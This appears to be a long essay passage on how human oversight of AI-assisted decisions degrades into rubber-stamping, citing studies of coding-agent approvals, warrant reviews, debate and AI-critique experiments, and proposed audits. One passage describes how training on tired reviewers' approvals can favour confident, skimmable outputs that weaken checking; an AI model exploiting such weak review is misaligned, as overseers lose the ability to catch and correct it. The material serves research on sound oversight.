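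Deciding first may fail partly because people can hold a correct view and not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, the trainees sometimes put a breast scan in the correct diagnostic category when the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed what they would do for the patient to fit the AI's estimate.

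Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further, arguing in *JAMA* that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct it will probably make the results worse, according to Medical Economics. The first block of the heart-sound experiment fits this argument, since physicians who accepted everything the AI said would have scored 90% instead of 81%. But they would have scored zero in the last block by doing the same, and they didn't know which block they were in. Removing the human check makes sense only if someone else would notice the malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to do that because they can see patterns across many patients.

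### Approving what AI agents do

A programmer who works with an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions a day, because the agent asks before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work.

The 97% approval rate for commands is weak evidence either way, since most commands are harmless. The lower rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users don't approve everything. A plan comes at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants done, though a user may also reject a sound plan because she wants something else.

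Anthropic also had a research company test the approvals directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of an ordinary request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. They therefore approved about 95% of the later ones, while ordinary users approve 97% of all commands. These two figures come from different groups, but together they are close to the hurried reviewer's rates, at which an approval adds less than half a percentage point of confidence.

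Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make human approval look bad. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and someone protecting her own company's database would probably check more carefully. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. The people who reached fifty requests may have been the ones who had been clicking fastest all along, but fatigue is the simpler explanation.

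*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. To judge a step properly, the user also has to keep in mind the agent's plan, what it has done so far and what might go wrong next, while doing her own work. Many users respond by turning the requests off. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point told Claude Code to stop asking for approval for at least one type of command.

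For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put effort into instructions and plans beforehand and used four shortcuts to check the code afterwards. They read the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof the code was right. They glanced over the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent.

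Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and some of them don't meet the definition of rubber-stamping. A developer who approves code because it passed well-designed tests would have rejected it if it had failed, so her approval still carries information even though she hasn't read the code. Approval based on reading the plan carries less, since the agent may not have kept to the plan. Approval based on trust in unfamiliar territory carries the least, because the developer has no way to notice a mistake. One participant, who had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

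### How reviewers lose the skill to review

The programmer with no experience of Go never had the knowledge to judge the code, but Mitchell and colleagues worry that experts will lose theirs, an effect they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that operators get less practice as a machine does more, yet still have to take over when it fails, usually in the hardest cases. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

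In Dhanorkar's interviews, a developer wanted to change something trivial, such as the text size, in a program an agent had written, and spent a long time working out how the code was organised. Someone who had written it would have known where to look. Not knowing the code also makes faults harder to find, and each time the agent fixes one, it may change other parts, so the developer has to review everything again.

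Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions, so approvals can also affect how the AI behaves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less careful. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, as long as developers count an approval as a success.

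How fast this happens is unclear. Much of the evidence on AI in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper comes from short experiments and users' own accounts. Liu and colleagues found that people did worse at reading questions after 15 minutes with an AI assistant, which fits the paper's argument, but their experiment didn't follow anyone for longer. One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine provides documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user must authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but practice might still teach some users which requests to check more carefully. So far, Anthropic's figures suggest that users most often adapt by no longer checking requests.

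### Minutes per warrant, seconds per claim

Judges were approving search warrants quickly long before AI agents existed. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a home. An officer submits a sworn written statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it gives good enough reason to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has said that this decision belongs to a "neutral and detached magistrate" because the officer is too involved in the case.

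de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, examined 33,465 applications that police filed through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when a judge opened each affidavit and when the judge decided. The median review took three minutes and three seconds. A tenth of the approvals took less than a minute. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end.

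The median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds, enough time to read about 670 words at 238 words per minute. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the time judges spent with the length of the affidavits they approved, and concluded that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of them. A substantial share were too long to read in the time spent, even at an implausible 650 words per minute. Judges spent hardly any longer on long affidavits than on short ones, with a correlation of only 0.069 between length and review time.

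The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. According to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says that it pointed out errors in the data almost a year before publication, and that by its own data judges spend about 12 minutes on average. That figure is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable to the study's median of three minutes. For example, nine reviews of three minutes and one of 93 minutes have a median of three minutes and a mean of 12. The study's mean was about nine minutes without 17 extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them. The longest of these was recorded as lasting 126 days, presumably because a judge had left a file open. So the two sides may largely agree on the times, and the median is the better guide to a typical review.

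A recorded time sets an upper limit on how long a person could have spent reading. In Utah that limit is generous because the recorded time also includes preparing the warrant. If the time is too short for the text, the judge didn't read all of it during that time. But a short time doesn't prove that the decision was wrong or even careless. Warrants for blood tests on suspected drunk drivers are nearly identical, and a judge who has seen hundreds can go straight to the few lines that differ. Some other applications are corrected versions of ones the judge has already read. De Figueiredo and colleagues repeated their analysis without such cases and found similar results, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how long a proper review should take. They also lacked the text of the applications that judges refused, so they couldn't compare good decisions with bad ones.

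The weak correlation may also understate the effect of length, because files left open add a lot of noise to the times. Length did have a statistically significant effect when the researchers controlled for other factors. A long review isn't necessarily a good one, either. Judges took more than twice as long over refusals as over approvals, which may mean that they look closely only when something seems wrong, but they also had to spend time typing a reason for each refusal.

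The researchers learned more about quality from reading a random sample of approved warrants than they could from review times. Several were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors the judge had missed. Reading can't reveal every fault, because nothing on the page shows that a sworn statement is false. Before the 2020 police raid in Louisville in which officers killed Breonna Taylor, a judge had approved a warrant based on an affidavit that contained false statements.

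A very short review time is nearly conclusive evidence by itself that human approval is a rubber stamp. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused more than 300,000 payment claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica obtained. An algorithm picked out the claims, and the doctors could sign off on rejecting them on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

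Patients have sued, arguing that California's rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the suit "highly questionable" and said it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The algorithm may have been right about most of these claims. But a person reads only about five words in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature added nothing to the accuracy of the decisions.

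### What the law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal attempt to prevent this. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those for hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

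The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14's weakness is that it mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, not what they actually do. The physicians with the failing heart-sound system knew its official accuracy, could check every recording and were free to overrule it, yet seven out of eight didn't mention that it was getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules in general list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can manage it at every decision. The EU's data protection authorities are a little stricter. Their guidelines on automated decisions under EU privacy law count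 human involvement only if it is more than a "token gesture" and the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two faults. First, people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because it reassures the public and lets officials and vendors blame the person overseeing the algorithm. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its choice and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both.

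His first claim is a little too sweeping. The physicians rejected more than half of the worst advice, and very experienced radiologists resisted almost half of theirs. But his proposal doesn't depend on how badly people review in general, because each agency would have to test its own reviewers on its own system.

### Testing whether approval means anything

The most direct test is for an agency to plant proposals with known faults among the real ones, count how many the reviewer catches, and withdraw any she misses before they take effect. If she handles 32 proposals a day and one of them is planted, the test takes about 3% of her time. After four weeks she has seen twenty planted proposals. If she has caught 16, her true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish her from someone who catches one in twenty. The agency should also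 check how she treats proposals known to be sound, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every planted error.

Planted errors work best when everyone agrees on what counts as an error. In a proposal about the rights of digital minds, a tester could reverse a figure, misquote a source or remove the main objection, but couldn't plant a mistaken view of what matters without first settling which view is right. So the test can show whether a panel of citizens is paying attention, but not whether its moral judgment is good.

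Comparing review time with the length of a document is an easy check. A 3,000-word proposal takes nearly 13 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so an approval after two minutes needs an explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for times that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. They warn that timing reviewers is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open without reading it.

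An explanation is harder to fake. An auditor could question reviewers about randomly selected approvals, using a short version of the thesis-style defence that Bodkin and colleagues propose. The auditor might ask for the best objection to the proposal and for a fact that would have led the reviewer to refuse it. Expecting such questions can change how people read. One developer in Dhanorkar's study reads every line an agent writes for important systems, because colleagues will ask in meetings exactly how the code works. However, an explanation shows only that the reviewer understood the proposal, not that she was ever inclined to refuse it.

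Whether a reviewer could really have said no depends on her circumstances. Mitchell and colleagues think that reviewers shouldn't benefit from what they approve or have to meet targets for volume. The best evidence is whether, after earlier refusals, anyone revised the proposal or sent it unchanged to a more agreeable colleague, and whether the person who refused is still reviewing. If nobody has ever refused, planting errors in new proposals can help show whether that is because the earlier ones were good. Timing matters too. A legislator who receives an AI-drafted budget on the last night before the money runs out can legally vote against it, and may have read it closely enough to know that she should, but if no other budget exists, she will probably vote for it anyway.

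## Whether AI help and selective checking can stretch human attention

Auditors of a large company examine the biggest payments, check only a sample of the rest and decide from that how far to trust the books. People who receive thousands of AI-prepared decisions could divide their attention in a similar way. They could also have AI systems criticise one another's work and judge only the points in dispute themselves.

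### What a random sample can find

If a share f of all items is faulty, a reviewer who checks n of them at random has this chance of finding at least one fault:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of decisions are faulty, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty decision. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 300 checks are enough for 10,000 decisions or 10 million. At half an hour each, the checks take one person about a month.

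Checking a sample leaves most faults in place. If 1,000 of 100,000 decisions are faulty, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The other 997 or so go ahead unless the agency stops and re-examines the whole batch. Sampling is even less likely to catch a single disastrous decision. If one of the 100,000 decisions would poison a river, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. The reviewer would have to check 95,000 decisions for a 95% chance.

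The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she catches four in five, 300 checks give a 91% chance of finding at least one. If she catches one in twenty, as testers did late in Anthropic's coding study, the chance falls to 14%. The sample should therefore be small enough for her to read each item properly, and the agency should test her with planted errors.

### Deciding which cases people see

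An agency could instead send people only the decisions that are irreversible or have very high stakes. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 decisions are irreversible. A reviewer with time for 300 can check all 200 and a random 100 of the others. Her chance of noticing a 1% fault rate among the ordinary decisions falls from 95% to 63%, but she sees every case the agency knows is dangerous. That is usually a good trade, because people can correct ordinary mistakes later.

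The method depends on sorting the decisions correctly. If the sorting software misclassifies ten irreversible decisions as ordinary, her random 100 have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Rules based on the type of decision are harder to get wrong. For example, a government could require people to review every constitutional change and every use of force, however an AI system rates the stakes. But such rules don't address Hanson's worry about small choices that are reversible individually but not together.

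Another way to sort is to ask the AI system how confident it is and send people the answers it doubts. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit cases. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searched the patient's records, chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. Under the scheme, answers above a threshold go through and a clinician reviews the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

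R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of answers that go through without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Showing that the arrangement was at least 76% reliable required human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4, but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. The formula implies that about 84% of its answers accepted without review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4. An agency that wants to save attention should therefore check how well a system's stated confidence predicts its errors, as well as how many errors it makes.

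No clinician reviewed cases in this study, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They calculate that meeting the target would require reviewers to get at least 68% right with Sonnet 5 and 81% with GPT-5.4. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment got 58% right when the AI's advice was always wrong. That was a different task, but it shows that 90% is an optimistic assumption for people who see the AI's answer first.

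For a target of 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases. Much of this effect comes from the method, so it doesn't prove that the savings vanish as standards rise. To allow for chance, the researchers set each threshold to reach five points above the target. An 85% target therefore required 90%, which is how well the reviewers were assumed to perform. With better reviewers, people could leave more cases to the AI.

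A test on a wider range of questions was less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. Letting people decide some of the questions on which the model had low confidence raised the total to only 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so handing people exactly those questions could have added almost nine points. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did little to identify them.

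The researchers also gave people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions and did not improve significantly when the model was wrong. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, and specialists might have caught more of the model's errors. Sending hard cases to people helps only if they do better than the AI on those cases.

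### Debate and AI critique

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. In AI critique, a second AI system looks for faults and a person checks the ones it reports, which should be quicker than searching for them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

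Debate could in principle achieve very high compression ratios. Suppose an AI system's case for a dam runs to 10 million words. The system divides the case into ten parts and describes each in 100 words. Its opponent names the part that contains a mistake, and the first system divides that part into ten again. After five rounds they reach ten passages of 100 words, which the judge reads in full. She has read about 5,000 words, a compression ratio of 2,000. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is part of theoretical work that tries to prove when rules like these let a judge verify work far too complex for her to check directly.

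The example works only if the opponent can find the mistake and the mistake is in one place, as a wrong calculation of the dam's height would be. But a complaint that the plan treats farmers unfairly may depend on all ten parts at once, in which case the judge can't settle it by reading one passage.

Early experiments used short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they had not read. Two people who had read the story, usually experienced student debaters, argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the conversations with the adviser. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters,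 debate did no better than a single adviser.

AI debaters did better in work published a few months later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges reached 88% accuracy with AI debate and 78% with a single AI adviser. People who had read the stories scored 89% in earlier research. The judges read at most 900 words about stories of roughly 5,000 words, so debate preserved nearly all the accuracy with about a sixth of the reading. More persuasive debaters also made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

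These judges had advantages that a minister might not have. Software marked which quotations were genuine, every question had one right answer, and the researchers kept only the 21 best of 30 judges. The comparison also makes debate look better than it should, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is much worse than a good AI system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges and found that debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. When the AI chose its own side, debate had no consistent overall advantage, though it helped judges when the AI chose wrongly.

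### The confirmation bias study

People who check AI work usually know that the system is right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of knowing this. It built on *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an experiment in which people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people without it.

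In the first of the 2025 experiments, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot for as long as they liked. The researchers chose questions so that the chatbot answered three out of four correctly when asked directly. Before questioning the chatbot, half of the participants read its arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate.

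People improved to 71% after using the chatbot, but they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to count as evidence of an overall benefit. The arguments helped when the chatbot was wrong, but it was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so the overall score barely changed.

The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested finding the exact meaning of the disputed word.

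The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. At 20 minutes a question, the participants spent about 1,700 hours on research and ended no more accurate than the answers they were checking. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

Recchia and colleagues suggest several reasons why the help didn't work. The list gave people more to think about and may have distracted them from their own line of inquiry. Experts judged only about 40% of its questions likely to be useful. The topics were also hard to learn in 20 minutes. Most worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after looking for evidence, even when those answers were wrong, and a bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Someone who confirms three of an answer's four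 claims may come to trust the fourth, even though it is the one that decides the question.

They also reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many gave their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model's when they didn't. That is a sensible way to use an adviser, but it works less well as models become able to answer every question their users can.

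Both experiments used very simple methods and models that are now old, so the study doesn't show that all assistance fails. It does set a standard that many earlier experiments avoided: checking an AI system's work should give better results than just accepting it.

### When people and AI do better together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023, supports the same warning with much more evidence. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. By that measure, teams did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. They tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

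These averages suggest how to divide the work in deliberation. An AI system may know far more than a farmer about what a dam would do to a river, but the farmer is usually the better judge of what she would give up for cheaper electricity. If so, people should spend their attention on questions about what they want and leave more of the questions about effects to other checks. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a forecast can shape what people think they want.

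Later debate experiments had better results, though against the easier comparison. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views, to judge claims about COVID-19. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. After a single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, it was 60%. People with mainstream views benefited most from having a second side. For the sceptics, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

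In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the largest of these human studies, with 507 participants. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in debates of at most 600 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

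Fifty-eight per cent is still a poor result on questions with two answers. The five commercial AI models that served as judges in other parts of the study answered between 85% and 93% of such questions correctly before any debate. A person who trusted one of them would have been right far more often than a person who followed the argument. Debate is worth the effort when people have reason to fear that an AI system is misleading them, but these experiments can't show how often that is.

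When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes within small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. A panel of citizens might therefore do best to vote separately after hearing both sides, at least on questions of fact.

AI critique can save a lot of time when people can check each fault themselves. *FactReview* (2026) describes a trial in which ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers with and without an AI tool that tested the papers' claims. With the tool's report, they identified 9.4 problems per paper in about 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 problems in 96 minutes on their own. That is more than six times as many problems per hour. They rejected about 15% of the tool's judgments on points they had missed. The trial was small, and it counted problems from a reference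 list, so it provides little evidence about faults that neither people nor the tool could see.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar gain in law. Courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant never responds, and reviewers must check that the case meets a list of requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some bad advice, and on most requirements they matched or beat the assistant alone. Each requirement is a narrow question, which probably helps, whereas Recchia's freelancers had to weigh conflicting sources in fields they didn't know.

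These methods may not be enough for people to keep up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research that compared four kinds of oversight, each set up as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four did worse as the stronger system improved. The paper also cites a finding that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise, so AI critics may have to improve just to remain as effective.

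### Auditing what people understand

Sampling can also test how well people understand the work they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues designed their comprehension audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI. An audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, even if hundreds of AI agents did the work. Independent technical experts choose contributions partly at random and partly because something looks wrong. They study the work, then call in at short notice the people responsible, so nobody has time to cram.

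The meeting might last ninety minutes. The contributors can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. They need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main choices, and to be familiar with the results and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain what happens inside the model, since nobody in the field fully can. Knowledge gained after they approved the work doesn't count.

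A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs would have a reason to hide what they don't know.

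By the sampling formula, if teams fail to understand a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits can therefore detect a general decline well, but they are unlikely to find the one badly understood change that causes an accident. No company has tried them yet, and auditors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to fail it.

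Each important aspect needs only one team member who understands it. That is realistic for large projects, but a team could pass even if nobody understands how the parts fit together. A parliament that borrowed the idea would need to ask at least some members about the whole proposal.

Comprehension audits stop a company from moving faster than its staff can follow, while requiring people to read only a sample. They don't increase how much people can understand per hour. They would also show whether people who relied on summaries, debates and AI critics had any understanding of what they approved.

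### Proofs that few people have read

Mathematicians can get around the shortage of readers with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The program rejects a proof, however persuasively written, if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) calls this a sound verifier because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, including that of the AI system that wrote the proof.

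People still have to read the statement whose proof Lean has checked. If someone accidentally leaves out the difficult case when translating a famous problem into the formal language, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and its definitions may fill only a few pages even when the proof fills thousands. Readers can then know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

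A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof, but most research by AI is harder to verify. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random-number settings or activity logs that others need to repeat a run.

Moral and political questions have no equivalent of Lean, because people disagree about the starting points. If the rule is that a dam is justified when its total benefits exceed its total costs, a program could confirm that a dam with larger benefits is justified. It couldn't determine whether a parliament should accept that rule when 4,000 people would lose their homes. Someone who rejects the conclusion can reject the rule, and checking can't show that she has made an error. Words such as "fair" are also a problem, because any definition precise enough for a machine favors one side of the argument.

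This also limits what a parliament can learn from the debate experiments. They show that judges can sometimes find a correct answer the experimenter already knows, but nobody knows the correct answers to questions about the rights of digital minds.

Machines can still check parts of a political proposal, such as whether its sums add up, its quotations are accurate and its computer models give the same results when someone else runs them. If such checks handled nine tenths of a 10-million-word case for the dam, the remaining million words would take almost two weeks of full-time reading and would contain most of the disagreement.
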